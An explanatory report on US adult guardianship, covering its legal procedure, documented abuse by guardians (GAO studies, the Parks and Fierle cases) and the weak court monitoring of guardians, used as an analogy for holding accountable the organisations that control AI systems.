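# What guardianship abuse teaches about checks on whoever controls a powerful AI

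## What is a guardianship, and why compare it with control of an AI?

A guardianship is a legal arrangement in which a court gives one person, the guardian, the power to make decisions for an adult who the court believes cannot decide alone. In the United States, state law governs guardianship. These adults usually have dementia, an intellectual disability, a brain injury or a serious mental illness. Older statutes call such an adult a "ward", but this report uses "protected person". A guardian may decide where the protected person lives, which treatments to accept and what to do with the bank account. The court that appointed the guardian must then supervise the guardian, often for years.

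Guardianship is relevant to AI because it is an old and well-recorded attempt to give someone this much power over another person while keeping a check on it. AI systems can now make decisions about people who had no part in choosing the system. *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) gives the examples of an AI that decides who gets a bank loan and one that schedules shifts for emergency crews. Each such system has a controller, meaning the developer, organisation or government that sets the AI's aims, instructions and limits. Some guardians have robbed the people in their care while the courts failed to notice. A controller could misuse an AI in a similar way, and the people affected might find it as hard to object as people under guardianship do.

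The terms vary by state. In many states, a guardian decides personal matters such as health care and housing, while a conservator manages money and property. California's courts use "conservatorship" for care of the person, control of the finances, or both, according to the Judicial Council of California's *Conservatorship*. *Summary of the Environmental Scan of Guardianship Abuse and Fraud* (Teaster, Wood and colleagues, 2023), a review for the US National Institute of Justice, uses "guardianship" for both roles, which is sensible except where the difference matters.

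### One case, from petition to end

Ruth Hale, a fictional woman, is 81, widowed and living alone in Tacoma, Washington. She has a house, a pension and $240,000 in savings. Over the past year she has left pans burning on the stove, stopped taking her heart medicine and twice paid a roofer for work he never did. Her daughter Karen asks the county's superior court to appoint a guardian and conservator.

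The steps below come from the Washington State Legislature's *Uniform Guardianship, Conservatorship, and Other Protective Arrangements Act* (2023), a version of a model act that a national drafting body offered to all the states in 2017. Ruth or anyone interested in her welfare may file the petition. Karen has to explain why her mother needs a guardian, what milder arrangements the family has considered, and, if she wants full powers, why limited ones would not be enough. A milder arrangement might be a power of attorney, in which Ruth picks her own agent, or supported decision-making, in which people Ruth chooses talk her through a decision and she keeps the legal power to make it. Karen must also name anyone whose contact with her mother she wants to restrict.

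Ruth must receive the papers in person within five court days, with a list of the rights she could lose in type no smaller than sixteen point. The judge then has sixty days to hold a hearing, unless someone obtains an extension. (In an emergency the judge may appoint first and hold the hearing within five days, but an emergency guardian serves for sixty days at most, with one possible renewal.)

Meanwhile the court gathers evidence of incapacity. It appoints a court visitor with training or experience in the kind of difficulty the petition describes. The visitor interviews Ruth in person, asks what she thinks of Karen as a guardian, visits her home and talks to her doctors. The visitor also chooses a clinician to examine her. If Ruth objects to that clinician, she may name another. At least fifteen days before the hearing, the visitor files a report on what Ruth can do alone, what she could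 do with help and what she cannot do. Ruth may hire a lawyer of her choice, and the court must supply one if she cannot afford one or cannot access her own money. The lawyer must argue for what Ruth wants, as far as anyone can establish it.

The hearing normally cannot go ahead without her. She may call witnesses, question the visitor and the clinician, and ask for a jury. Before appointing a guardian the judge must find, by clear and convincing evidence (a stricter standard than the one in most civil suits), that:

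- Ruth cannot meet essential needs for health, safety or self-care, because even with help she cannot take in information or make or communicate decisions;
- a guardian is necessary to prevent a significant risk of harm;
- nothing less restrictive would meet the need.

Old age, eccentricity, poverty or a diagnosis alone does not justify a finding of incapacity. The legislature also made that finding a legal rather than a medical decision, so the clinician's opinion does not settle it.

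Suppose the judge appoints Karen to both jobs, with full powers. A full guardianship carries every power available under the statute. The judge may grant one only if a limited guardianship, which transfers only the decisions named in the order, would not be enough. Karen can now decide on her mother's care, housing and medical treatment. She must give fourteen days' notice before moving Ruth to a new home, unless the move is already in a plan she has filed or the court has authorised it. She can keep a relative or friend away for up to seven business days if she has good cause to think that person is a danger to Ruth, but a longer ban needs a court order.

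The rights Ruth loses depend heavily on where she lives. Uekert and Van Duizend's 2011 article *Adult Guardianships* lists the rights a person loses under a full guardianship: to manage money, buy or sell property, consent to medical treatment, marry, vote and sign contracts. In Washington, Ruth keeps the right to vote and marry unless the judge makes specific findings against her. In many other states, the Center for American Progress reports, people under guardianship lose the vote automatically, or at the discretion of a judge or even the guardian. Procedure also varies by state, court and judge. The 2011 article quotes a Utah judicial committee that complained in 2009 that courts there removed a basic right "with all the procedural rigor of processing a traffic ticket". Ruth's case follows the written law more closely than some courts do.

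As conservator, Karen next files an inventory of everything her mother, Ruth, owns. The inventory is the baseline for each later accounting, which is a periodic statement of money received, spent and held. The judge may make Karen buy a bond, which is insurance that repays Ruth if Karen steals or mismanages her money. Or the judge may instead accept a bank's signed receipt confirming that it will release the money only on a court order.

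After that, Karen must file regular reports. Guardians in many states file them every year, but in Washington the judge sets an interval of one, two or three years. The Washington State Legislature's *Guardian's report* section requires Karen to describe Ruth's mental, physical and social condition, her living arrangements and the services she has received, to account for any funds, and to give Ruth a copy of the report. Karen fills in the report herself, on the Washington Courts' thirteen-page *Guardian/Conservator's Report* form (2022).

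Ruth's death would end the guardianship, and Karen would file a final report. If Ruth recovers, or turns out never to have needed a guardian, the court can restore her rights, and she may ask it to do so herself. If the court instead removes Karen for failing in her duties, it will usually name a successor, so the guardianship continues.

### Who serves, who pays and who watches

Judges in Washington follow an order of priority when choosing a guardian. Someone already serving as the adult's guardian in another jurisdiction comes first, followed by a person the adult has nominated, the adult's health care agent, a spouse or partner, a relative or friend who has shown special care, and finally a certified professional. The judge may depart from this order in the adult's interest. A professional guardian is a person or company paid to act for several unrelated people, at least three in Washington.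 Care home staff may not serve as guardian to a resident unless they are family. Some states and counties run a public guardian's office for people who have no willing relative and can't afford a professional.

The protected person generally pays the costs of the case. Ruth pays the court visitor's fee unless that would cause her substantial hardship, in which case the county pays. The judge can charge the fee to Karen instead, and must do so if the petition was frivolous. Ruth's lawyer's fees may also come out of her savings. She could therefore end up paying most of the costs of a case she fought and lost.

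State courts are responsible for monitoring guardians, but they are poorly suited to it. Most lawsuits end with a judgment, but Teaster and colleagues point out that in a guardianship the work begins with the appointment, and that judges in some places have an incentive to close cases fast. In all but 17 states, the judges who hear guardianship cases also hear felonies, divorces and traffic matters. According to Washington Courts, the local superior court is best placed to act quickly for the person under guardianship, including by replacing the guardian, while a state board shares the supervision of professional guardians.

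### How many people

Nobody knows how many guardianship cases are open in the United States. Teaster and colleagues call 1.3 million the best estimate available. The National Center for State Courts, a research body that serves the courts, produced that figure in 2016 from uneven reports by selected states. Business Insider attributes the same number to the center's Brenda Uekert, along with an estimate that courts oversee at least $50 billion in conservatorship assets.

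An earlier estimate shows how uncertain such numbers are. For their 2011 article, Uekert and Van Duizend found usable counts of open adult cases in only three states and the District of Columbia. The pooled rate was 664 cases per 100,000 adults, which gave 1.5 million cases when applied to the country's adult population. But the District had 362 cases per 100,000 adults, while Arkansas and Vermont each had more than 1,400. Ohio, with far more people than the other three places combined, pulled the rate down. A plain average of the four rates would have given about 2.1 million. Uekert and Van Duizend allowed for anything from under 1 million to over 3 million, and they left out conservatorships.

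So the drop from 1.5 to 1.3 million doesn't show that guardianship became rarer. The National Center on Elder Abuse's *Guardianship and Elder Mistreatment* cites a 1987 Associated Press figure of 300,000 to 400,000, but it covered only the elderly and can't be used to calculate a growth rate. Teaster and colleagues' survey of state court offices showed progress, in that respondents from at least 14 states could readily produce a total for their own courts.

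### What makes the power near-total

The first of three relevant features is Karen's wide discretion. She owes her mother, Ruth, a fiduciary duty, the legal duty to use her power loyally and carefully for Ruth's benefit, and the Washington act forbids her to substitute her own moral or religious values for Ruth's. These standards of conduct constrain Karen but leave the particular choices to her. She initially decides, for example, whether Ruth would be better off in a care home or whether an old friend's visits upset Ruth.

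Ruth's objections also carry little weight. She has a right to object to a move or a report and to ask for her freedom back. But a judge has already found that she cannot evaluate information, so a complaint from her can seem to confirm that finding, and Karen controls the money she would need to pursue it. Teaster and colleagues describe people in her position as having lost many civil rights, depending on others for care and being unable to advocate for themselves.

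Finally, Karen supplies most of what the judge knows. Courts learn of abuse from guardians' reports, from complaints, from Adult Protective Services (state agencies that investigate mistreatment of vulnerable adults) and from visitors who check on people after the appointment. Teaster and colleagues found all four routes limited in practice. Most states have no formal complaint process and no programme of visits, so the information courts receive on a schedule comes from guardians reporting on their own conduct.

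None of this is unusual on its own. A fund manager has wide discretion and writes the client's reports, but an unhappy client, unlike Ruth, can take the money elsewhere.

### Accountability, and who plays which part

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) gives "accountability" a meaning that is narrower and easier to test than its usual one, which covers almost anything good in government. Someone is accountable when another party can demand an explanation of their conduct, question and judge the answer, and see to it that consequences follow. The consequences only have to be possible, and another body may impose them, as when an audit office exposes waste and leaves the punishment to parliament. Openness alone is not enough, because information can be public without any particular body having to examine it.

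On paper, Karen is accountable. She must report, the judge can question her report, and the court can remove her or order her to repay what she lost. But if nobody reads the report, the requirement produces only paperwork.

Kun applies the same definition to AI and says bluntly that without its last part, the sanction, there is no accountability. Regulators, auditors or voters may ask the questions. Kun sometimes treats the AI itself as the party that must answer, but also speaks of questioning whoever is responsible for it. The second version is more useful because an AI has no savings to repay from and no licence to lose.

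| Role | In a guardianship | Where an AI decides for others |
|---|---|---|
| Protected person | The adult whose decisions have passed to someone else | The borrower, patient, worker or citizen for whom the AI decides |
| Guardian, or controller | A relative, a professional or a public office | The developer, the organisation using the AI, or a government |
| Monitor | A state court and its visitors | A regulator, auditor or court, where one has the authority |

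The AI corresponds to the help a guardian hires, so it has no row of its own. Karen may delegate her mother's daily care to an agency, and the court can name people who must be told when she does, but Karen is still the court's appointee. The comparison is imperfect, if only because no judge appointed the developer.

Debates about AI often fail to separate whether a system does what its controller wants, which researchers call alignment, from what restrains the controller. A perfectly obedient AI would serve a thieving guardian as well as an honest one. It might serve the thief better than a human bookkeeper would, because a bookkeeper might object to a forged invoice. Guardianship can teach us little about alignment, but it offers decades of evidence on what happens when a court puts one person in charge of another's life and relies on reports, visits and the threat of removal to keep the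 guardian honest. The rest of this report is about restraining the controller.

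## What have guardians done with their power, and how common is abuse?

Ruth and Karen are invented, but investigators have documented many real guardians who emptied bank accounts, threw out family photographs or left people in filth, sometimes in detail down to the individual cheque. Nobody knows how common such abuse is in the United States, though several federal bodies have tried to find out.

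### Twenty proven cases

The best-known attempt to measure how common abuse is came from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress. The chairman of the Senate Special Committee on Aging asked it to find out whether allegations against guardians were widespread, examine some closed cases, and test how states screened prospective guardians. GAO's *Guardianships* (2010) gives detailed results on the closed cases and the screening but does not establish how widespread the problem was.

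For the closed cases, GAO's investigators looked for guardians who had been convicted of a crime or found civilly or administratively liable in the previous 15 years. They favoured professionals, agencies with many clients, and relatives who had taken a lot of money. They also considered location, the number of victims and whether the guardian had taken federal benefits. They chose 20 cases from 15 states and the District of Columbia, in which guardians had stolen or improperly obtained $5.4 million from 158 people. Because GAO sought serious cases, these figures don't represent guardians in general.

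The losses were also uneven, with two people losing nearly half the money. An accountant in Colorado took about $2 million from a 101-year-old woman, and a taxi driver in Missouri took $640,000 from a retired antiques dealer with Alzheimer's disease. Nearly half the victims, at least 78, were clients of a single agency in Alaska, whose officers took or mismanaged an estimated $454,000. Few victims therefore lost an amount close to the average of about $34,000.

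Most of the methods were simple. An accountant in Iowa wrote himself 21 cheques from one woman's estate while leaving her rent and prescriptions unpaid. The Alaskan agency bought mental health services for a veteran at a rate 1,500 percent higher than necessary, and charged him twice for the same work. Other guardians did worse than steal. A social worker in Kansas was guardian to a resident of the unlicensed group home he ran with his wife, a nurse. The couple sexually abused residents for almost two decades and billed the abuse as therapy to Medicare, the federal health insurance programme. It came to light because children on a school bus saw residents working naked on the couple's farm. A federal court sentenced the husband to 30 years in prison and the wife to 15, and the judge said the home would still have been in business if the children had not seen the residents.

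GAO concluded that courts had failed to screen the guardian properly in six of the 20 cases and to supervise the guardian in 12. In 11 cases, courts and the federal agencies that paid the victims' benefits did not share what they knew. The Missouri case is weaker evidence about courts than the others, because apparently no judge gave the taxi driver the legal power he abused. The driver, who had a conviction for armed robbery, kept the antiques dealer in a basement in a diaper. GAO describes the driver as a guardian, but officials told GAO that no probate hearing had taken place, because the old man appeared to consent as lawyers drew up one document after another.

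Guardians ordered to repay the money often repaid little of it. The Colorado accountant owed more than $2.5 million and had paid $4,366 by June 2010. The taxi driver had paid nothing. Two victims in the District of Columbia fared better, because the companies that had sold their guardian a bond covered $70,000 of the $97,000 the court ordered.

### Two applicants who did not exist

GAO's investigators also tested whether states would certify someone unsuitable as a professional guardian. Thirteen states had certification programmes at the time. The investigators chose Illinois, Nevada, New York and North Carolina, which required neither fingerprint checks nor lengthy training. They invented two applicants, one with $30,000 of debt, a repossessed car and a credit score of 528, and another with a dead person's Social Security number. The applications listed a fake law degree and experience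 at a guardianship firm that did not exist.

Both applicants met the requirements in all four states. In New York they took a seven-hour course with no test, and the court system listed them online as eligible for appointment in up to five counties. The investigators studied for and passed the exams in the other three states. None of the courts or certifying organisations checked the applicants' credit, validated their Social Security numbers or verified their credentials.

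GAO picked states where it expected weak checks, so we can infer little from its result about the other nine programmes. No judge appointed either applicant, and a bonding company might have turned down the one with debts. Still, officials in Illinois and Nevada told GAO that local courts ran no background or credit checks, so a court there could have appointed a certified impostor without further screening.

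### April Parks: removal from home, and theft

April Parks owned a Las Vegas company called A Private Professional Guardian. In 2013 she knocked on the door of Rudy and Rennie North, a couple in their mid-seventies who lived alone with a few hours of help a day. Their daughter lived ten miles away. Parks told them she had a court order and was removing them from their home, the journalist Rachel Aviv recounts in WNYC Studios' *Elderly People, Stripped of Their Rights*. Boulder City Review's *Ex-guardian pleads guilty to exploitation, theft* describes the sale of their possessions.

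According to the Las Vegas Review-Journal editorial *Victims of guardianship travesty finally receive justice*, The Vegas Voice, a monthly paper for older readers, published the first reports, which led to a longer investigation by a daily. A local television station, KTNV, also pursued the case for years. The authorities began investigating Parks in 2015. A grand jury indicted her in March 2017, and police arrested her in Pennsylvania within hours. Aviv's article in The New Yorker, which made the case famous, came out seven months later.

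The indictment listed 270 counts against Parks, her husband, her office manager and her lawyer, including racketeering, theft, exploitation and perjury, according to the Nevada Attorney General. In November 2018 Parks entered an Alford plea, in which a defendant admits only that prosecutors could prove their case. Prosecutors said hundreds of victims lost more than $550,000 to overbilling and theft, according to Associated Press' *Ex-Appointed Guardian Admits Exploiting Wards Of The Court* (2018). Parks sometimes billed people extra for home visits to deliver holiday gifts.

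On 4 January 2019 a judge sentenced her to 16 to 40 years in prison and ordered her to pay almost $560,000 in restitution, the Las Vegas Sun reported. The office manager received seven to 18 years and the husband two to five. The lawyer had cooperated with prosecutors and faced probation.

Rudy North put his own loss at more than $1 million, Associated Press (2018) reported, and said that he and his wife now shared a bedroom in their daughter's house. The figure is only his own estimate, but it is nearly twice the restitution for all the victims together, which illustrates how a guardian can do great financial damage without committing a theft that a prosecutor can prove. Parks had a court order when she removed the Norths from their home, which was probably the worst thing she did to them.

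### Rebecca Fierle: medical decisions

A guardian's medical decisions can do harm that no financial statement would reveal. *Environmental Scan of Guardianship Abuse and Fraud, Full Report* (Teaster, Wood and colleagues, 2023) describes allegations against Rebecca Fierle, a private professional guardian in Florida. Fierle allegedly placed do-not-resuscitate orders, which tell medical staff not to try to revive a patient, on numerous people in her care without permission from their families or a court. One man reportedly asked her to remove the order, as did his family and his doctor, but she refused. He later died of asphyxiation, and because of the order, staff did not try to revive him.

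The Orange County Comptroller found that Fierle had billed one hospital about $4 million over a decade for guardianship services. She allegedly charged both the hospital and the client for some of the same work, at different rates. A Florida newspaper reported in October 2019 that she was under criminal investigation over the orders. When Teaster and colleagues wrote their account, she was on trial for aggravated abuse and neglect of an elderly person.

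A careful comparison of accounts might have revealed the double billing, but not the do-not-resuscitate orders, because they cost the client no money. Death is also irreversible, whereas a court can order a guardian to repay stolen money.

### Protected people with no family

The Norths had a daughter, and Fierle's client had relatives who argued with her, but many protected people have nobody. ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, has investigated companies that act as guardians for such people in New York, where the main complaint was neglect. A California case in GAO's 2010 study shows how neglect and theft can go on when no relative is watching.

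A temporary employee in a county public guardian's office had the job of taking cheques out of the post and depositing them in clients' accounts. Over two years she stole $90,000 from six clients, including $58,470 in pension cheques belonging to a retired schoolteacher. She testified that a colleague with 22 years in the office had told her to do it and taken a share. She kept cashing cheques after moving to another job.

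Prosecutors did not charge the colleague with those thefts, but they found others during their inquiry. In one month she had taken $600 from the account of a nursing home resident who had only $3,000, and spent it on perfume for herself. She had also claimed $225 for jewellery for the same woman, including earrings for pierced ears, though the woman's ears were not pierced. When clients moved into care, she threw away the contents of their homes to avoid storing them. One woman came back from hospital to find everything she owned gone, including her photographs. The colleague placed several clients almost an hour away in homes run by her friends. An investigator called one of these homes "a complete hellhole".

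The temporary employee pleaded guilty in 2006 and received five years and four months in prison. Her colleague was convicted by a jury in 2008 and received nine months in jail. GAO counted 20 victims and about $97,000 stolen, but nobody audited the accounts of the office's hundreds of other clients, so the real totals may be higher.

Neglect without theft seems to attract lighter penalties. A certified professional guardian in Washington failed to visit one man for nearly eight months and ran up unnecessary fees on another's estate. She received disciplinary letters for both cases and was still guardian to 86 people when GAO published its study.

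### Why nobody can give a rate

GAO could not determine how common abuse by guardians was because it could find neither the number of people with guardians nor the number whom guardians had abused. It contacted state courts, federal agencies, advocacy groups and a professional association, and found no organisation that systematically tracked guardianships or complaints about guardians. State lists of certified guardians often left out relatives who served as guardians. If a lawyer stole from a client while acting as guardian, the only public trace might be in the bar association's records. GAO collected hundreds of allegations from 45 states and the District of Columbia, covering 1990 to 2010, but one lawyer supplied more than 300 of them. GAO had not verified the allegations and warned readers not to treat them as proof.

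In 2016 GAO again could not say how common abuse was, according to Teaster and colleagues' summary of its findings. It described eight cases from the previous five years. Guardians had spent clients' money on themselves, and one had also gone months without contacting clients, withheld their monthly allowances and failed to provide them with clothing. GAO chose both these eight cases and its earlier 20 as illustrations, so the smaller number doesn't mean that abuse declined.

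In 2016, the federal government had just launched a national system to collect the findings of Adult Protective Services, and a GAO official told the Senate that the system would be able to record which abusers were guardians. But when Teaster and colleagues looked, fewer than half the states were submitting data on abusers.

In June 2021, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Robert Casey wrote to the Justice and Health departments to ask about data on abuse by guardians. The letter led the National Institute of Justice, the Justice Department's research arm, to commission a review in four parts: a survey of the literature, a study of what data the states had, an analysis of the law and practice around that data, and a summary. The literature covered nearly four decades and included congressional hearings, court decisions, academic research and press reports, but none of it gave a reliable estimate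 of how common abuse is.

For the second part, the team held 20 interviews in early 2022 with 25 people from 16 states and two national organisations. Most worked in the offices that administer state courts. No state expert could say how common confirmed abuse was, even in states with good computer systems and active monitoring. Some said staff would have to read the files one at a time to find out. Even a count of removed guardians wouldn't show how common abuse is, because a court may also replace a guardian who has fallen ill. In one state with an advanced system, auditors passed their concerns to local judges and never learned what the judges had done.

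The team then sent a survey to more than 200 people. Only 34, from 20 states, answered any of it, and 17 of those finished. The evidence is therefore limited, but it agrees with the interviews. The table shows the answers of the 17 respondents who said their state office could count its guardianship cases.

| What the office could count across the state | Respondents who said yes, out of 17 |
|---|---|
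| Annual reports that arrived on time | 14 |
| Cases with a complaint or concern about the guardian | 3 |
| Guardians removed for cause | 3 |
| Guardians who faced criminal prosecution | 2 |

So these offices found it much easier to count late paperwork than mistreated people.

A count also depends on the definition of abuse. In Minnesota, the National Center for State Courts studied 139 conservatorships that state auditors had rated "concern of loss", their most serious rating. Only one professional conservator had been convicted of financial exploitation. When the center widened the definition to include any case with criminal charges, a judge's finding of loss, an order to repay or an actual repayment, it counted 31 cases. That is 22 percent of a group auditors already considered suspicious, so it cannot serve as a rate for conservatorships in general.

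### Relatives or professionals?

The evidence on who commits abuse depends a great deal on the source. Newspapers and campaign groups tend to concentrate on professionals like Parks, but Teaster and colleagues conclude that most guardians who commit financial abuse or neglect are relatives.

| Where the cases came from | Who the guardians were | What they had done |
|---|---|---|
| 114 published court decisions, 2015 to 2021 | Mainly relatives, where the relationship was known | About three-quarters concerned money |
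| 22 news stories, July 2015 to December 2016 | 18 outsiders and six relatives | All financial, because the researchers collected nothing else |
| 20 guardians named in Adult Protective Services findings in Virginia, fiscal years 2019 to 2021 | All relatives or friends | 19 cases of neglect and one of financial exploitation |

Reporters found mostly abuse by outsiders, while courts and social workers found mostly abuse by relatives. The type of harm reported also depends on the source. Lawsuits tend to be about money, whereas a social worker who visits a home is well placed to notice neglect.

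In the court decisions, Teaster and colleagues report only one private professional guardian among 91 cases of non-criminal misconduct. But the accused in the wider set included 11 lawyers serving as guardians, who can't reasonably be counted as family carers. The summaries identified 27 guardians as relatives and did not give the relationship in another 15 cases. "Mainly relatives" is a fair description, though the numbers are small.

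These counts also don't show that a relative is more likely than a professional to be abusive, because most states don't know how many guardians of each kind they have. If relatives hold most guardianships, they could account for most of the abuse and still be safer on average. A relative usually looks after one person, but a professional may look after hundreds. Paul Kormanik, a professional guardian in Ohio who pleaded guilty to theft and tampering with records, had more than 400. A monitor might catch the most abusers by concentrating on families, but to prevent the greatest harm by any single guardian, it would look first at the biggest professional caseloads.

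### Abuse by a guardian and abuse by the system

Teaster and colleagues distinguish theft, neglect or mistreatment by a guardian from what they call systemic guardianship abuse, in which the harm comes from how courts appoint guardians, how much power they grant and how they supervise it. For example, a judge might appoint a guardian for someone who had no lawyer, or grant full powers where limited ones would be enough. A court might keep choosing the same professional without asking whether that person has time for another client. Teaster and colleagues treat more than 20 protected people per guardian as a warning sign, and Kormanik had 20 times that many.

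Systemic abuse can happen without anyone breaking the law. The review cites a newspaper investigation of a hospital in Richmond, Virginia, that routinely used one lawyer to file its guardianship petitions. The lawyer then became the patients' guardian and quickly moved them into nursing homes, even when relatives were willing to care for them. Hospitals have a reason to want this, since a patient with no one to approve a discharge keeps occupying a bed. A judge who looked at each appointment separately might find nothing improper.

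The distinction matters for AI too. A company that secretly uses an AI to steer customers towards worse loans resembles a dishonest guardian, and a monitor could in principle catch and punish it. But suppose a government lets an AI decide who receives a benefit, gives applicants no practical way to object, and never asks whether the AI needs that power. Everyone involved may be following the rules. Catching dishonest controllers would not help those applicants, because the rules themselves are at fault.

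The Parks case belongs under both headings. A court punished Parks for stealing, but a court had also given her the power to take two people out of their home even though their daughter lived ten miles away.

### Are most guardians honest?

Many people who know the system well believe that abuse is uncommon. In 2005 a New York court commission on fiduciary appointments said that abuses were relatively few but well publicised, and that most appointments were uncontroversial and gave vulnerable people much-needed help. For a 2021 paper, researchers interviewed nine judges who regularly handled guardianship cases. None thought abuse was pervasive, though almost all could describe at least one instance of it. In one state with its own fraud investigators, 13 percent of 1,800 allegations against professional guardians led to a finding of some violation, and the vast majority of those violations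 were technical. Eight professionals lost cases over five years.

Guardians may also be less of a danger than other people with similar powers. A 2020 study of confirmed reports in selected counties of six states found 102 abusive decision-makers, of whom 90 held a power of attorney and only five were guardians. This doesn't show that guardianship is safer, because far more people may have signed a power of attorney than have a guardian. But people who avoid the courts by signing a power of attorney can still be stolen from.

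Exposés are an unreliable guide to how guardians usually behave, because reporters look for shocking cases and have little reason to write about a guardian who pays the bills and visits every week. GAO also selected its cases for severity. In 1987, the Associated Press sent 67 reporters to examine more than 2,200 guardianship files. They found good guardians as well as serious abuses, but it was the abuses that prompted hearings in Congress.

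The reassuring evidence has a similar weakness, because it comes largely from cases that someone noticed, and judges' impressions depend on what reaches them. When officials in Texas reviewed more than 55,000 guardianships, they found 5,261 in which the protected person had died without the guardian telling the court. Forty percent of the files lacked required reports. Most of those guardians may have been careless rather than dishonest, but a court that doesn't know whether someone is alive can't vouch for how the guardian treated them. Dismissed complaints are also ambiguous. In another state, 86 percent of allegations against certified professionals went unsubstantiated, some because the facts were wrong and others because investigators couldn't gather enough evidence.

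One court official told Teaster and colleagues that without better data, there was no empirical support for the good news about guardians either. That seems right. Most guardians are plausibly honest, and no study contradicts this. But even if only one guardianship in a hundred were abusive, about 13,000 people would have a guardian who mistreats them, based on the best available estimate of 1.3 million cases.

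## Why did courts and watchdogs miss it, and why have reforms fallen short?

In 2010, GAO blamed poor court supervision in 12 of the 20 cases of abuse it examined. Reporters had described the same weakness in 1987, and in the years between, lawyers, judges and legislators held national conferences on it, wrote standards for courts and amended the law in many states. Courts now demand more reports from guardians than they did in 1987, but they have made much less progress in checking whether the reports are true or in acting when something looks wrong.

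### What reporters found in 2,200 court files

In a year-long investigation published in September 1987, Associated Press reporters examined more than 2,200 guardianship files chosen at random from courts across the country. The Los Angeles Times ran the series as *Guardianship* (1987). Congress reprinted it that December, according to *Guardian Accountability Then and Now* (Hurme and Wood, 2002), a history of court monitoring by two lawyers who had spent years trying to improve it.

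| What the reporters looked for | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Accountings missing or incomplete | 48% |
| Nothing on file after the guardian's appointment | 13% |
| At least one report on the protected person's health and well-being | 16% |
| Protected person absent from the hearing | 49% |
| No lawyer for the protected person | 44% |
| No medical evidence | 34% |
| No sign that a hearing took place | 25% |

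Random selection makes these figures better evidence about ordinary guardianships than GAO's hand-picked cases. But the figures measure paperwork and procedure, and a guardian who never files an accounting may still be taking good care of someone. Some of the gaps may also have been lawful, because only 45 states required regular accountings, and the Los Angeles Times article on hearings reported that only 28 required a lawyer for the person facing guardianship.

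The empty files were still alarming. A clerk in Ada County, Idaho, pulled 12 that contained only the order appointing the guardian. All 12 protected people had died, and nobody had closed their guardianships or filed final accountings. In Spokane County, Washington, where interns checked the files, a reporter picked 13 at random and found nine that lacked financial reports or were for people who had died.

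A full set of accountings could also fail to reveal theft. Judges in San Diego routinely signed the accountings that the lawyer Robert Kronemyer filed for his client, while Kronemyer took hundreds of thousands of dollars in cash and bonds. A friend of the client became suspicious only after the client's death.

Having a lawyer didn't always help either. Minnie Monoff, 82, had recovered from a stroke and wanted control of her life back. Her guardian obtained an emergency order to put her in a nursing home, and a nurse sedated her before the sheriff took her there. Her court-appointed lawyer had waived the hearing without speaking to her. He told the Associated Press, in a story published in the Los Angeles Times, that he had believed the guardian's petition and was worried about the summer heat. Monoff needed five weeks to get the guardianship overturned.

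### What later surveys found

The series set off nearly two decades of reform. In 1988 the American Bar Association brought together 38 judges, lawyers, doctors and others, who recommended ways to hold guardians accountable. A 1991 study for the association proposed ten steps to improve monitoring. AARP, a membership organisation for older Americans, supported volunteers who visited protected people and checked accounts for 53 courts, but ended its support after seven years. National standards for probate courts followed in 1993, and states rewrote their rules on bonds, reports and penalties.

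Three surveys asked people who work with guardianships how their local courts behaved. The first was part of the 1991 study. *Guardianship Monitoring* (Karp and Wood, 2007) reported the second and compared it with the first. The National Center for State Courts ran the third in 2020, and *Adult Guardianship Monitoring* (Robinson, Trescher and Hamilton, 2021) reported the results.

| Survey | People who answered | Reports on the protected person's well-being |
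|---|---|---|
| 1991 study | 194 on this question | 67.5% said their court required them |
| 2005 | 387 | 74.2% said their court required one every year |
| 2020 | 542 | 83.5% said they were due every year |

The 16 percent from 1987 and the 83.5 percent from 2020 measure different things, so they don't show that the problem is nearly solved. The reporters counted documents, whereas the surveys asked people what courts require. The survey respondents were also volunteers, and Robinson and colleagues warn that they may come from courts with better practices than most. Practice can fall far short of the rules. In the 1991 study, 43 states had a law requiring reports on well-being, but respondents in only 18 of them said that courts uniformly enforced it.

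Later counts of real files are less encouraging. In Texas, 40 percent of files lacked required reports, which is not much better than the 48 percent that lacked accountings in the Associated Press's count. The Washington Post reported in 2003 that one in five guardians in the District of Columbia since 1995 had gone years without reporting to the court.

In the 2020 survey, only 5 percent of respondents said that nobody was responsible for reviewing guardians' accountings. But a respondent in California called the reviews "cursory", one in Virginia doubted that they went into any depth, and another said that a court had done nothing after someone pointed out obvious billing irregularities. 39 percent said that nobody visited protected people after a guardian was appointed.

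Judges and court administrators described a more active system than other respondents did. Sixty-three percent of them said that a court investigator reviewed the reports on well-being, compared with 33 percent of all respondents. Robinson and colleagues suggest that judges and administrators may know more about what their courts do. Judges and administrators may also have been describing the official procedure, while guardians described their own experience of it.

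Some courts did improve, so poor monitoring is not inevitable, even in a court with a long history of it. In 1987 a court commissioner in Phoenix received information on 60 guardianships a day and audited 12 cases a year. Two decades later, Karp and Wood chose four courts to visit because their monitoring was exemplary. One was in Maricopa County, which includes Phoenix, and another was in Ada County, where the clerk had found the 12 files of dead people.

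### Why courts don't notice

Courts work by closing cases, but a guardianship can stay open for decades. Once the judge signs the order, most of the people who might object leave the case. In the 2020 survey, 39 percent of respondents said the protected person's lawyer had no further role after the appointment, and only 8 percent said the lawyer routinely stayed active. Only 9 percent said their court held regular hearings on whether a guardianship should continue. In 1987 a 68-year-old woman wrote to the judge from a Colorado nursing home to say she had recovered. He had not answered. He told the Associated Press that a guardianship is "done unless someone calls it to the court's attention".

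Few courts have enough staff to look for problems. A probate judge in Providence, Rhode Island, told the reporters in 1987 that he had no support staff, no welfare workers and no money, and that he did not know where the people under guardianship were. A Denver judge asked guardians only for financial reports because he could not afford to monitor living conditions as well, and he was scared by what he might be missing. In 2020, 45 percent of judges and administrators surveyed said funding for monitoring was unavailable or clearly insufficient, and 20 percent said it was sufficient.

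Judges also usually look at one file at a time, but some kinds of abuse are visible only across several. A judge reading one accounting might see nothing unusual in a payment to a home care company, even if the guardian has sent money to the same company in six cases and is married to its owner. Most courts in the 2020 survey could count their guardianships by computer, but only 15 percent of judges and administrators said their court recorded whether a guardian was licensed. This problem would be worse with AI. A lender's AI might reject thousands of applicants for reasons that seem defensible one by one, so a regulator that examined only individual complaints could easily miss a pattern of unfair treatment.

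Only about a quarter of courts in the 2020 survey recorded complaints as data, and 9 percent of respondents said their court had no procedure for dealing with them. Without a record of earlier complaints, a judge may treat the fifth one about a guardian as an isolated family quarrel.

Finally, judges depend on the guardians they are supposed to supervise, because they need someone to take new cases and to replace any guardian they remove. One respondent in 2020 said that the local court repeatedly let guardians file late, most likely because affordable replacements were hard to find. Only 6 percent of respondents said that their court fined guardians for late reports. The people a court sends to check the facts may not be independent either. In Oregon in 1987, the Associated Press found cases in which the court visitor was the secretary of the lawyer who had filed the petition.

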